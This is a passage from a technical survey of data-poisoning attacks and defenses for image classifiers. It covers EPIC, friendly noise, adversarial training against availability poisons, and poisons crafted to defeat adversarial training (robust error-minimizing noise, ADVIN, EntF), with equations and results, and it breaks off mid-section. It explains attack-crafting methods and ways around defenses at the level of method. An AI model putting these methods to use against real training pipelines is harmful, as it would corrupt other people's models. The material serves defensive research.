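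## EPIC and friendly noise: adaptive attacks considered by the defenders

Adversarial poisoning training stopped most of the targeted attacks tested against it, but it made training many times slower. Two defenses from 2022 were designed to give similar protection in close to the normal training time. EPIC (Effective Poison Identification) drops suspicious images during training, and friendly noise adds a perturbation to every image. The same three researchers designed both and argued that an informed attacker would struggle against either, but they ran such an attack only against friendly noise.

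### Effective and ineffective poisons

EPIC is based on the observation that a gradient matching attack doesn't need all its poisons to succeed. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tried different combinations of 500 poisons to find the smallest set that made the attack succeed. They call the poisons in this set effective, because the attack works with them alone and fails without them. Only 8% of the poisons (40 images) were effective when the victim trained a network from scratch, compared with about 90% when the victim retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network.

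Their explanation is that the attacker can change each pixel only slightly, and for most images no small change produces a gradient close enough to the target's. Matching is harder when the victim trains from scratch, because the gradient then has far more dimensions. The 8% figure is rough because nobody could try every subset of 500 poisons, and another small set might also have worked.

Yang and colleagues found that dropping the images with the highest loss, or those the model was least confident about, removed many clean images and still missed effective poisons. Gradients were a better way to identify them. During training, the gradient of an effective poison moves away from those of its own class and toward the target's. Because each poison starts from a different photograph, its gradient takes a different path, and for a while it resembles neither the gradients of its class nor those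 of the other effective poisons. The gradients of ineffective poisons stay in larger groups.

### How EPIC drops isolated images

EPIC lets the network train normally for K epochs. After that, it checks each class every T epochs. It computes a gradient g_i for every image, using only the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer, which costs little more than computing the loss. It then chooses m medoids, which are images that represent the others well:

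$$\min_{S:\,|S|=m}\ \sum_{i}\ \min_{j\in S}\ \lVert g_i-g_j\rVert_2$$

The sum covers all images in the class. An exact solution is intractable, so EPIC picks the medoids greedily, one at a time. It then assigns every image to its nearest medoid and permanently removes any medoid with no other image assigned to it.

For example, suppose each gradient is a single number and a class has six images, with gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0, 3.1 and 6.0. With three medoids, EPIC picks one from each group. The image at 6.0 is alone in its group, so EPIC drops it. If there were another image at 6.1, EPIC would keep both.

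Yang and colleagues set the number of medoids to 10%, 20% or 30% of the data and started the checks after 10, 20 or 30 epochs respectively. They checked every two epochs in a 40-epoch run and every ten in a 200-epoch run. The table shows their results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 1% poison and a budget of 8/255.

| Epochs | Defense | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
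| 40 | None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 min |
| 40 | Adversarial poisoning, half of each batch | 1% | 90.7% | 2 h 2 min |
| 40 | EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 min |
| 40 | EPIC, 30% medoids | 1.0% | 87.0% | 17 min |
| 200 | None | 45% | 95.0% | 1 h 18 min |
| 200 | EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1 h 50 min |
| 200 | EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.7% | 1 h 35 min |

EPIC gave about the same protection and accuracy as the adversarial poisoning defense in less than a fifth of the time. EPIC's checks take time, but training speeds up as the dataset shrinks. EPIC still lowers accuracy considerably. With 20% medoids and 200 epochs, the model made about twice as many mistakes as the undefended one.

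When the victim retrained only the last layer, EPIC cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. It was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack based on gradient matching, whose success rate fell from 78.5% to 11.6%.

Yang and colleagues also prove that dropping images barely affects how the training loss falls, as long as the remaining images have nearly the same overall gradient as the full dataset. This theorem puts no limit on attack success.

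### An attack that nobody ran

The paper assumes an attacker who knows the defender's architecture, training procedure and defense, but its experiments did not include one. They used poisons either supplied by the attacks' designers or newly generated with the standard attacks, and none were adapted to EPIC.

Yang and colleagues instead argue that an adaptive attack would be hard, because the effective poisons would have to cluster in gradient space. An attacker could craft poisons whose gradients follow similar paths throughout training, but the researchers consider this computationally prohibitive and likely to weaken the attack. The attacker could also choose starting photographs whose poisons end up clustered. The researchers argue that picking similar photographs isn't enough, because the loss is so irregular that similar images can lead to quite different poisons, and they leave a better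 selection method to future work.

The attacker may need less than the first part of this argument implies. EPIC keeps a medoid if at least one other image belongs to it, so pairs of poisons would be enough. Someone who can upload images could find the 40 or so effective poisons and submit each twice. Exact copies have identical gradients, but a defender can easily remove them. Slightly altered copies would be harder to find, though their gradients might diverge during training. Clustered poisons have already evaded the nearest-neighbor filter in the spam experiments. The same approach would be easy to try against EPIC, but there appears to be no published test.

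Souri and colleagues later took up the question about starting photographs. They generate starting images and try to match each image's gradient, not only the sum of the gradients, to the target's. With just 25 of these poisons in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 30% of the time, while ordinary gradient matching never did. If only 8% of any set of poisons could be effective, only two of these 25 would be. The small share that Yang and colleagues found may therefore be specific to randomly chosen photographs. Poisons that each match the same gradient might also lie closer together, but Souri and colleagues did not include EPIC among the seven defenses they tested.

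### Friendly noise

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, look at the loss around each effective poison. To change a photograph's gradient greatly with only a small change to the image, the attacker has to find a nearby point where the loss changes abruptly, and the loss there is higher than in the surrounding region. This is consistent with the finding that effective poisons are not the images with the highest loss, because a loss filter compares different images, while this peak appears only when the poison is compared with slightly altered versions of itself.

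A small push should therefore move a poison off its peak and spoil the gradient match. Friendly noise looks for the largest push that leaves the model's prediction about the same:

$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\zeta}\ D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)-\lambda\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2$$

Here f_θ gives the model's predicted probabilities for image x_i. The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the noise leaves those probabilities unchanged and grows as the noise shifts them. The second term rewards larger noise, and λ sets the balance between the two. ζ limits the noise per pixel, usually to 16/255.

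After training for five epochs, the defender computes the friendly noise once for each image and keeps it fixed. This noise falls mostly on parts of the image where the network tolerates changes, so it may leave the attacker's perturbation intact elsewhere. The defender therefore also adds random noise, drawn anew at every training step. The main version, Bernoulli noise, randomly raises or lowers each pixel value by 16/255.

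The combination reduced the success rate of gradient matching with a budget of 16/255 from 75% to zero in 20 trials. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%, and training took 37 minutes. The adversarial poisoning defense also reduced attack success to zero, with 91.3% accuracy, but took four and a half hours.

The defense was much weaker when the victim retrained only the last layer. Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 35% of the time, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 79.4%. MetaPoison's success rate dropped from 45% to 20%, but only the defended model was trained with data augmentation, which may account for part of that drop.

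The optimized noise may contribute little. In Liu and colleagues' own comparison, uniform random noise of up to 32/255 also stopped every attack, with 91.6% accuracy, marginally better than with the full defense. In *Mendata*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023) compared fixed friendly noise with fixed random noise in 15 configurations, each on the same 20 poisoned datasets. They adjusted the amounts of noise so that accuracy was similar. The attack succeeded in 45 of 300 runs with friendly noise and 47 of 300 with random noise.

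### From counting noise patterns to running the attack

Liu and colleagues argue that the random noise makes an adaptive attack impractical, because the attacker would have to make the poisons work under all 2^p possible patterns of Bernoulli noise, where p is the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which gives 2^3072 patterns.

But an attacker doesn't have to try every noise pattern. They can draw a few at random at each crafting step and improve the poisons' average performance on those, which estimates the average over all patterns. Gradient matching had already overcome random crops and flips this way. There may still be no poisons within the perturbation budget that survive most noise patterns, but we can't determine that by counting the patterns.

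Liu and colleagues tried an adaptive attack by changing Sleeper Agent to add random Bernoulli noise to the poisons while crafting them. In a second version, they also added friendly noise saved from earlier runs. They made 24 poisoned datasets for each version and trained for 40 epochs.

| What the attacker adapted to | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, friendly and random noise |
|---|---|---|
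| Nothing | 83.5% | 21.5% ± 8.4 |
| Random noise | 80.3% | 31.1% ± 9.5 |
| Random and friendly noise | 79.1% | 30.5% ± 9.4 |

They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot succeed, because the results lie within one standard deviation of each other. But the adapted attack succeeded almost 1.5 times as often as the original, and overlapping standard deviations don't show that two averages are the same. If the ± figures describe the spread across 24 datasets, each average is uncertain by only about two points, so the nine-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If they describe the uncertainty of the average itself, the rise could easily be due to chance.

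The defense still prevented more than half of the adapted attack's successes. But the adaptation was modest, because the saved friendly noise stayed fixed as the poisons changed. The adaptation also covered only the backdoor attack. Nobody adapted ordinary gradient matching, even though the paper reports zero successes for it and an informed attacker would most want to overturn that result.

Even so, the experiment is more informative than the argument about EPIC because it estimates how much a simple adaptation might gain, and there is no such estimate for EPIC. Readers can also see the results and disagree with the conclusion.

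### What other researchers reproduced

Huang and colleagues tested the version of friendly noise that uses Bernoulli noise and confirmed its main result: gradient matching failed in all 20 trials. Accuracy fell from 92.0% without a defense to 88.5%, a somewhat larger drop than in the original paper. The defense also cut the success rate of a backdoor attack from 89.5% to 12.9%.

EPIC has had more outside tests, including tests in *PureGen*, by Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, and in *SAGE*. The table compares results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with networks trained from scratch. The rows for Yang and colleagues use 20% medoids.

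| Test | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, EPIC | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 8/255 | 45% | 1% | 95.0% | 89.7% |
| Bhat and colleagues | 44% | 10% | 94.8% | 85.1% |
| *SAGE*, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | 94.9% | 87.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, 16/255 | 90% | 0% | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, 16/255 | 85% | 25% | 92.0% | 88.4% |
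| *SAGE*, 16/255 | 95% | 5% | 94.9% | 87.9% |

The outside tests confirm that EPIC stops most of these attacks, but not that it stops nearly all of them. Five successes in 20 trials, where the original tests had none, would rarely happen by chance. The researchers were all promoting their own defenses, so they had little reason to tune EPIC carefully. But they used standard poisons, so the attacks that succeeded weren't designed to evade EPIC. Bhat and colleagues also report that ordinary JPEG compression of the training images often worked better than the earlier defenses.

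*SAGE* also counted what EPIC removed. In training from scratch, EPIC discarded about 40% of the dataset but fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons. Discarding 40% at random would have removed about 200. This may be what Yang and colleagues predicted, if the discarded poisons included nearly all the effective ones and the rest were harmless. Or losing so much data may disrupt the attack in some other way. Dropping the same number of images at random and measuring attack success would help decide between these explanations, but *SAGE* does not report this comparison.

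*SAGE* did not reproduce EPIC's original result on Tiny ImageNet. Yang and colleagues reported that EPIC reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 40% to zero in ten trials. In 20 trials, *SAGE* found a success rate of 30% both with and without EPIC, although EPIC had discarded 40% of the images.

De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, tested EPIC on networks whose last layers the victim retrains. They reproduced its protection, with zero success for all three attacks they tried, but not its accuracy. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to between 70% and 74% with 10% or 20% medoids, and to between 16% and 33% with 30%. A ten-class model with 16% accuracy is barely better than guessing, so an attack's failure against it means very little.

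De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Their victim retrained on 500 new images, 50 per class, as is common when adapting a pretrained network to a small dataset. Yang and colleagues had reused all 50,000 images the network had already trained on. *SAGE* also used the full dataset, and accuracy stayed at about 94.6% even after EPIC had discarded some 9,200 images. A defender with plenty of data can tolerate such losses, but with 50 images per class, repeated removal soon leaves too few to learn from.

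## Adversarial training against availability poisons: the guarantee and its price

EPIC and friendly noise defend against attackers who alter about 1% of the images. Adversarial training can still work when an availability attacker has altered all of them, and Tao and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that holds however the attacker chooses the changes. However, this limit is useful only under certain conditions, and adversarial training has a drawback.

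### Two ways to make images useless for training

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, protect images with error-minimizing noise. The noise δ lowers the loss on each image until a network has almost nothing left to learn from it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

This is the adversarial training objective with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. The attacker trains a surrogate for a few steps, adjusts the noise to reduce the loss further, and repeats until the surrogate makes almost no errors. With noise of up to 8/255 on every training image, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 19.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.0% to 8.2% on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos.

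The alternation seems to matter. Tao and colleagues tried a simpler version that adjusts the images once, against a network already trained on clean data, and the victim still reached 61%. One likely reason is that a trained network already fits most images, so the noise doesn't have to carry much information about the label.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, raise the loss instead. They train a network on clean data, freeze it, and perturb each image until that network misclassifies it, but keep the correct label. In one version, every class has a fixed wrong class, so the frozen network classifies all hens, for example, as ostriches. A new network trained on these images learns to associate ostrich features with the label "hen", and then classifies real ostriches as hens. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.6% to about 6%, worse than guessing.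 On the full ImageNet, the version with fixed wrong classes reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%.

A loss filter would flag few of these poisons, because the victim network correctly classified 99.99% of its poisoned training images. It correctly classified only 6% of the unaltered originals. As with BadLabel, the poisons have a high loss under a network trained on clean data and a low loss under the network trained on them.

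### The theorem

Suppose the attacker moves each input x to a poisoned copy x̂ at a distance of at most ε and leaves the label y alone. Then, for any classifier f and any loss ℓ,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-\hat x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

The left-hand side is the risk (the average loss on clean data), which the defender wants to lower but can't measure. The right-hand side is the adversarial risk on the poisoned data, which the defender tries to minimize through adversarial training.

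The proof takes three steps. If x̂ lies within ε of x, then x lies within ε of x̂. The maximum loss over all inputs within ε of x̂ is therefore at least the loss at x. Since this holds for every example, it also holds for the average. For a single pixel, if the attacker moves the brightness from 0.50 to 0.53 and the defender searches 0.03 in both directions, the search runs from 0.50 to 0.56 and includes the original value.

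Tao and colleagues state the result for whole distributions. They limit the attack by the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the furthest that any part of the clean distribution has to move to become the poisoned one, and they treat a changed label as an infinite distance. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the poisoned examples, so it covers an attacker who knows the defense and one who alters the entire dataset.

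### When the bound is worth something

The defender has to measure distance the same way the attacker does. Tao and colleagues show how much this matters with images that have a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The digit alone identifies the class, so an ordinary network ignores the vehicle. When they randomized the digits at test time, accuracy fell to 49%, and adversarial training with a limit of 0.3 on every pixel raised it only to 52%. When they instead let the inner search change the digit completely but not the vehicle at all, accuracy reached 91%.

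The defender's budget must also be at least as large as the attacker's, or the search may not reach the original input. The theorem does not cover examples with flipped labels or entirely new examples, since neither has a clean original with the same label nearby.

Finally, an upper bound helps only if it is low. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has an adversarial loss of 2.3 on any data, so the theorem guarantees only that its clean loss is at most 2.3. Training must reach a low adversarial risk on new data as well as on the training images. The defender can't verify this exactly, because the usual search takes a few gradient steps and may miss the worst perturbation.

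Even good models have much lower robust accuracy than clean accuracy. The top entry for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially trained models, classifies 93.7% of unmodified test images correctly, but at most 73.7% of images perturbed by up to 8/255. If a model had that robust accuracy on poisoned data, the theorem would guarantee a clean accuracy of only about 74%. The theorem doesn't guarantee most of the protection seen in experiments.

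### The toy case in numbers

The earlier toy case shows where the protection comes from. It has one strong feature with mean 1 and many weak features with mean 0.01, with the signs reversed in the other class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and every feature has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·x. If μ is the vector of clean means and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, its accuracy on clean data is

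$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

The best weights for clean data equal the means. Then w·μ is 1 + 10,000 × 0.01², which is 2, and the length of w is √2. Their ratio is 1.41, which gives an accuracy of 92%.

An attacker with a budget of 0.02 shifts the mean of every weak feature from 0.01 to −0.01. Ordinary training then gives the weak features negative weights, so w·μ is 1 − 1 = 0 and the accuracy is 50%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a ratio of 1 and an accuracy of 84%. Adversarial training with the same budget finds this classifier. In effect, it moves each mean in the training data toward zero by the budget, stopping at zero, and uses the result as the weight, so the weak features, with their poisoned mean of −0.01, get a weight of zero.

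The attacker can also push the weak features the other way, from 0.01 to 0.03, so that an ordinary learner relies too much on them. Adversarial training subtracts 0.02 and almost exactly recovers the right weights.

| Training data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 84% |
| Weak features reversed | 50% | 84% |
| Weak features strengthened | 90% | 92% |

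The first row shows that even on clean data, adversarial training discards the weak features and loses eight points of accuracy. With 40,000 weak features, the drop is almost 15 points, because ordinary training on clean data would reach nearly 99%, while the strong feature alone still gives 84%. On reversed data, ordinary training would then be right only 9% of the time.

The theorem's bound on clean error holds in this example. The ordinary learner has 8% error on the reversed data and 50% on clean data. Its adversarial error on the reversed data, which gives the bound, is 51%, so the bound indicates a problem that the ordinary training error does not. For the classifier that uses only the strong feature, the clean error is 15.9% and the bound is 16.4%.

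### What adversarial training recovered

Tao and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, giving attacker and defender the same perturbation budget of 8/255. One attack, L2C, published by Feng and colleagues in 2019, trains a second network to produce the perturbations and took more than five days. The other five took less than 40 minutes each. Two of these five perturb each image separately, and three add the same pattern to every image in a class.

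| Poison | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| L2C | 15.8% | 82.8% |
| Each image pushed toward a wrong class | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Each image pushed toward its own class | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| One pattern per class, toward a wrong class | 9.4% | 86.4% |
| One pattern per class, toward its own class | 13.6% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 84.6% |

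The poisons lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by at most 2.4 points compared with adversarial training on clean data. Almost all of the remaining gap to 94.6% comes from the defense itself. The model did slightly better when trained on images pushed toward their own class than on clean ones, as the toy case predicts for strengthened features. But each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of 1.5 points may be due to chance.

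Random noise of the same size stopped targeted poisons in the friendly noise experiments, but here it raised accuracy by about two points or less for five of the six attacks, so the defender has to search for the worst perturbation. FAT, a variant of adversarial training that uses milder perturbations, beat the standard version by 1 to 3.2 points on five of the six attacks.

The defense also improved accuracy in every test on a two-class subset of ImageNet, jellyfish and bulbuls (a kind of songbird). The budget was 0.1, about three times the usual one, but the test set had only 100 images, so each image counted for one percentage point. On SVHN, the budget limited the overall change to an image, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, to 0.5. Adding clean images to the poisoned data raised accuracy under both ordinary and adversarial training.

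Other researchers confirmed the result on their own poisons. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training restored accuracy to about 79% even when they slightly raised the budget for the noise, while the best of four kinds of data augmentation reached 58.5%. Fowl and colleagues tested more alternatives against the poisons with fixed wrong classes:

| Defense | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
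| None | 7.3% |
| Adversarial training | 83.0% |
| Differentially private training | 24.6% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 15.9% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 11.9% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 10.1% |
| Cutout (blanks out part of each image) | 8.1% |
| Random noise | 6.6% |

Private training's failure isn't surprising, because it limits the influence of each single example, and here all 50,000 examples push the model in related wrong directions. Adversarial training is well suited to defending against these poisons because the clean images are adversarial examples for the poisoned network. Each lies within 8/255 of a training image, and the network misclassifies it.

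None of these attackers designed their poisons with adversarial training in mind, so the accuracies of 83% to 87% don't show how well it works against attackers who do. The theorem also covers those attackers.

### Guessing the attacker's budget

A defender rarely knows the attacker's budget. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with several budgets on poisons made with a budget of 8/255.

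| Defender's budget | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 84.6% | 82.7% |
| 6/255 | 87.5% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 84.3% | 88.1% |
| 2/255 | 92.0% | 52.8% | 22.5% |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.5% | 24.2% | 11.2% |

A defense budget half the attacker's was enough in both cases, and against adversarial examples it gave over five points more accuracy than the full budget. At a quarter, most of the protection was lost. Tao and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10 when they limited the overall size of the change to 0.5. The defender's best budget was about 0.25 against poisons that perturb each image separately, 0.4 against optimized class patterns, and 0.1 against random patterns. A budget that was too large reduced accuracy only slightly.

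The toy case suggests why a defender's budget smaller than the attacker's can be enough. The attacker moved the reversed features by 0.02, but their mean in the training data is only −0.01, so a defender's budget of 0.01 reduces their weights to zero. With a budget of 0.005, the features keep part of their negative weight, and accuracy is 67%. The guarantee requires the defender's search to reach the original input, but making the poisoned features unreliable may be enough protection in practice.

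A defender who saves accuracy this way gives up the guarantee, and attackers can exploit that. The noise in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), for example, is designed to keep the loss low during adversarial training too.

### What adversarial training costs now

Fowl and colleagues warned that adversarial training on clean ImageNet reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%. They don't give the perturbation budget, which strongly affects accuracy, and the figure is out of date as a general estimate. In *Generalist++* (2025), a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training at 4/255 reached 64.0%, and a newer method raised this to 65.5%, still more than ten points below ordinary training.

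In the broadest comparison, *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench and looked up the accuracy of ordinary models. The table includes only the models for which he found the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Average accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
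| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

These averages include models from as early as 2018, and later ones do better. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of the robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. Some of this improvement comes from better architectures, which also helped ordinary models. The figures for ordinary models come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes, so a gap of a point or two for any one model means little. The newest model dates from 2024, so the drop in accuracy from adversarial training may have shrunk since.

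The top RobustBench model for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 93.7%, only about one point below the ordinary model on the same leaderboard. But it is a much larger network, and its designers trained it on an extra 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. A defender whose data are all poisoned would need a clean source for such images, because a generator trained on the poisoned set might reproduce the perturbations.

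Adversarial training still substantially reduces accuracy for defenders with smaller networks and no extra data. At 8/255 on clean CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 in the budget experiment reached 85.1%, against 94.5% with ordinary training, so it made between two and three times as many mistakes. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports 80.6% at the same budget and only 60.2% at 16/255. The attacker chooses the budget, and many of the targeted attacks described earlier used 16/255. A defender who wants the guarantee against noise of that size would have to accept roughly 60% accuracy, unless a better training recipe helps.

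Adversarial training also requires more computation. Tao and colleagues used seven search steps for each update, and each step requires about as much work as an ordinary update, so training takes roughly eight times as long. *Generalist++* cuts the search to three steps on ImageNet but still describes the added computation as a barrier to large-scale use.

Defenses that need less computation may work as well against some of these poisons. When Zhu and colleagues compressed the training images into fairly low-quality JPEGs, accuracy against error-minimizing noise reached 86.3%, slightly above the best result with adversarial training. But compression has no comparable guarantee, so an attacker who expects it might find noise that survives.

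### When some of the data are clean

The case for accepting adversarial training's lower accuracy weakens quickly once the defender has some clean images. Huang and colleagues poisoned 80% of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 normally on the mixture. The network reached 86.9% accuracy, more than it usually achieves with adversarial training at 8/255. With the poisons of Fowl and colleagues, a mixture with only 10% clean images gave 85.3%. Training on the clean 10% alone gave 82.3%, so almost all of this accuracy came from the clean images.

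On ImageNet, ordinary training on a mixture with 10% clean images reached only 47.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% on fully clean data. A defender who knows that most of the images are poisoned therefore has more reason to consider adversarial training there.

Clean images from other classes also don't help a network learn a poisoned class. When Huang and colleagues poisoned only the birds in CIFAR-10, the network failed on birds and classified the other nine classes normally. They also poisoned all the training photographs of 50 people in a face recognition dataset. The model recognized those people 16% of the time and the 10,525 others 86% of the time. The poisons of Fowl and colleagues lowered the 16% to 8%. Using adversarial training to recover those 50 faces would probably also lower the accuracy for everyone else.

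## Availability poisons built to defeat adversarial training

The attackers in those tests expected ordinary training, but since 2021 several teams have designed poisons to defeat adversarial training. The first attacks relied on budgets much larger than the defender's, where the clean-risk theorem doesn't apply. Later attacks use the same budget as the defender. One makes the theorem's limit too high to be useful, while others reduce only robust accuracy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

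### Noise prepared for the defender's search

Adversarial training defeats ordinary error-minimizing noise by finding a point near each image where the loss is high again and training the network on that point. The training curves in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* show the loss on these poisons rising with the defender's budget until it matches the loss on clean data.

The paper's robust error-minimizing noise takes this search into account. The attacker solves a problem with three levels:

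$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_p}\ \max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon_d}\ \ell(\theta;\,x+\delta+\xi,\,y)\Big]$$

Here δ is the attacker's noise, with budget ε_p, and ξ is the defender's perturbation, with budget ε_d, which the attacker has to guess. For each image, the attacker's program finds the ξ that raises the loss most, adjusts δ to lower the loss under that perturbation, and repeats. It also trains the surrogate on the resulting images, as a defender would.

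This works only if ε_p is larger than ε_d. Otherwise the search range includes ξ = −δ, which restores the original image, so the highest loss in the neighborhood can't fall below the surrogate's loss on the clean image. The proof of the clean-risk theorem uses the same step.

The noise also has to work after random crops and flips, so the attacker averages over several of them at each step. Without this averaging, noise prepared for a defender at 4/255 left accuracy at 89.4%, the same as on clean data. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker used this averaging and perturbed every training image with a budget of 8/255.

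| Defender's budget | Clean data | Ordinary error-minimizing noise | Robust noise prepared for 2/255 | Robust noise prepared for 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.7% | 13.2% | 20.6% | 27.1% |
| 1/255 | 93.7% | 22.1% | 22.6% | 28.2% |
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| 3/255 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 46.2% | 35.8% |
| 4/255 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 75.1% | 48.2% |

The robust noise did far more damage than ordinary noise against defenders with budgets from 2/255 to 4/255, but even 4/255 is only half the attacker's budget. Noise designed for a stronger defender was also slightly less effective against a weaker one.

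The attack's effect also depended on the defender's network. Noise crafted on a ResNet-18 transferred well to a ResNet-50, which reached 40.7% accuracy at a defender's budget of 4/255. A DenseNet-121 reached 81.5%, less than two points below its accuracy on clean data. The researchers suspect this is partly because the DenseNet-121 has difficulty with adversarial training, since it also did worse than the others on clean data.

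Mixing in clean images weakened the attack further. With 80% of the images poisoned and a defender at 4/255, accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 79.4% for training on the clean 20% alone, so the network still learned a good deal from the supposedly unlearnable images. At 2/255, both figures were about 83%, so the poisoned images contributed almost nothing.

### ADVIN: features of the wrong class

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) introduces ADVIN, an attack that adds features of a wrong class to each image and leaves the label correct. Fowl and colleagues had used the same idea against ordinary training, causing a network to classify real ostriches as hens. But they took the features from an ordinarily trained network, and adversarial training makes a network insensitive to most such features.

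Wang and colleagues found that poisons crafted on an adversarially trained network lowered robust accuracy from its normal 50% to about 30%. Those crafted on an ordinary network left it close to 50%, even with a large budget.

All images in a class also have to share the same wrong class. Choosing the wrong class separately for each image failed, whether the choice was random or was the wrong class with the highest or lowest predicted probability. The features in bird photographs, for example, would then point to many different classes, and the network would learn no consistent error.

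The final version starts with a randomly initialized surrogate instead of a pretrained one. It alternates between adding wrong-class features to the images and adversarially training the surrogate to recognize those features as the wrong class. This makes the surrogate more like the victim, which also starts from random parameters and sees only poisoned images. The change lowered robust accuracy from 31.4% to 0.6%, and crafting the poisons took less than one epoch of training.

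The attacker's budget in these experiments was 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range. The next table shows how a ResNet-18 performed on CIFAR-10 as the defender's budget varied. Robust accuracy is measured on test images perturbed by up to 8/255.

| Defender's budget | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, ADVIN | Robust accuracy, no poison | Robust accuracy, ADVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
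| 2/255 | 92.6% | 18.1% | 29.3% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 90.2% | 22.2% | 41.1% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 56.5% | 51.7% | 0.6% |
| 16/255 | 67.9% | 67.4% | 52.5% | 44.3% |
| 32/255 | 34.5% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 27.8% |

The main result, a drop in clean accuracy from 85% to 56%, is for a defender with a quarter of the attacker's perturbation budget. The clean original is far outside the region this defender searches, so the result is consistent with the theorem. Raising the defender's budget to 16/255, half the attacker's, removes almost all of the poison's damage to clean accuracy. But accuracy is still only 67%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training on clean data. An attacker who can use large perturbations therefore does harm even when the defense works, because the defender has to train with a large budget, which itself greatly reduces accuracy.

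Some of the damage at 8/255 comes from the size of the noise alone. With the same budget of 32/255, the error-minimizing noise of Huang and colleagues lowered clean accuracy to 73.4%, and on SVHN the noise reduced it more than ADVIN did.

A defender might notice ADVIN during training. The network correctly classified more than 95% of the poisoned training images after the defender had perturbed them, compared with about 70% for clean data. Such a good fit is suspicious in adversarial training, for the same reason that Anti-Backdoor Learning uses low loss to flag images. The attack also needs nearly complete control of the data. With 80% of the images poisoned, clean accuracy was still 80.6%, compared with 74.0% when training on only the clean 20%.

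### EntF: making the classes overlap

By 2022, the usual view was that adversarial training withstands these poisons if the defender's perturbation budget is at least as large as the attacker's. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) credits EntF ("entangled features") with challenging this view. Wen, Zhao and colleagues introduced the attack in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (2023). With both budgets at 8/255, EntF lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 points, about as much as discarding 83% of the training data.

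The earlier attacks give the network an easy pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails on clean images. EntF instead makes images from different classes look alike to the network, so it can learn less from them with or without adversarial training.

The attacker first adversarially trains a reference network on clean data, with a budget of 4/255. Let h(x) be the output of its second-to-last layer for image x, and let μ_y be the average of these outputs over all clean images in class y. The attack has two versions:

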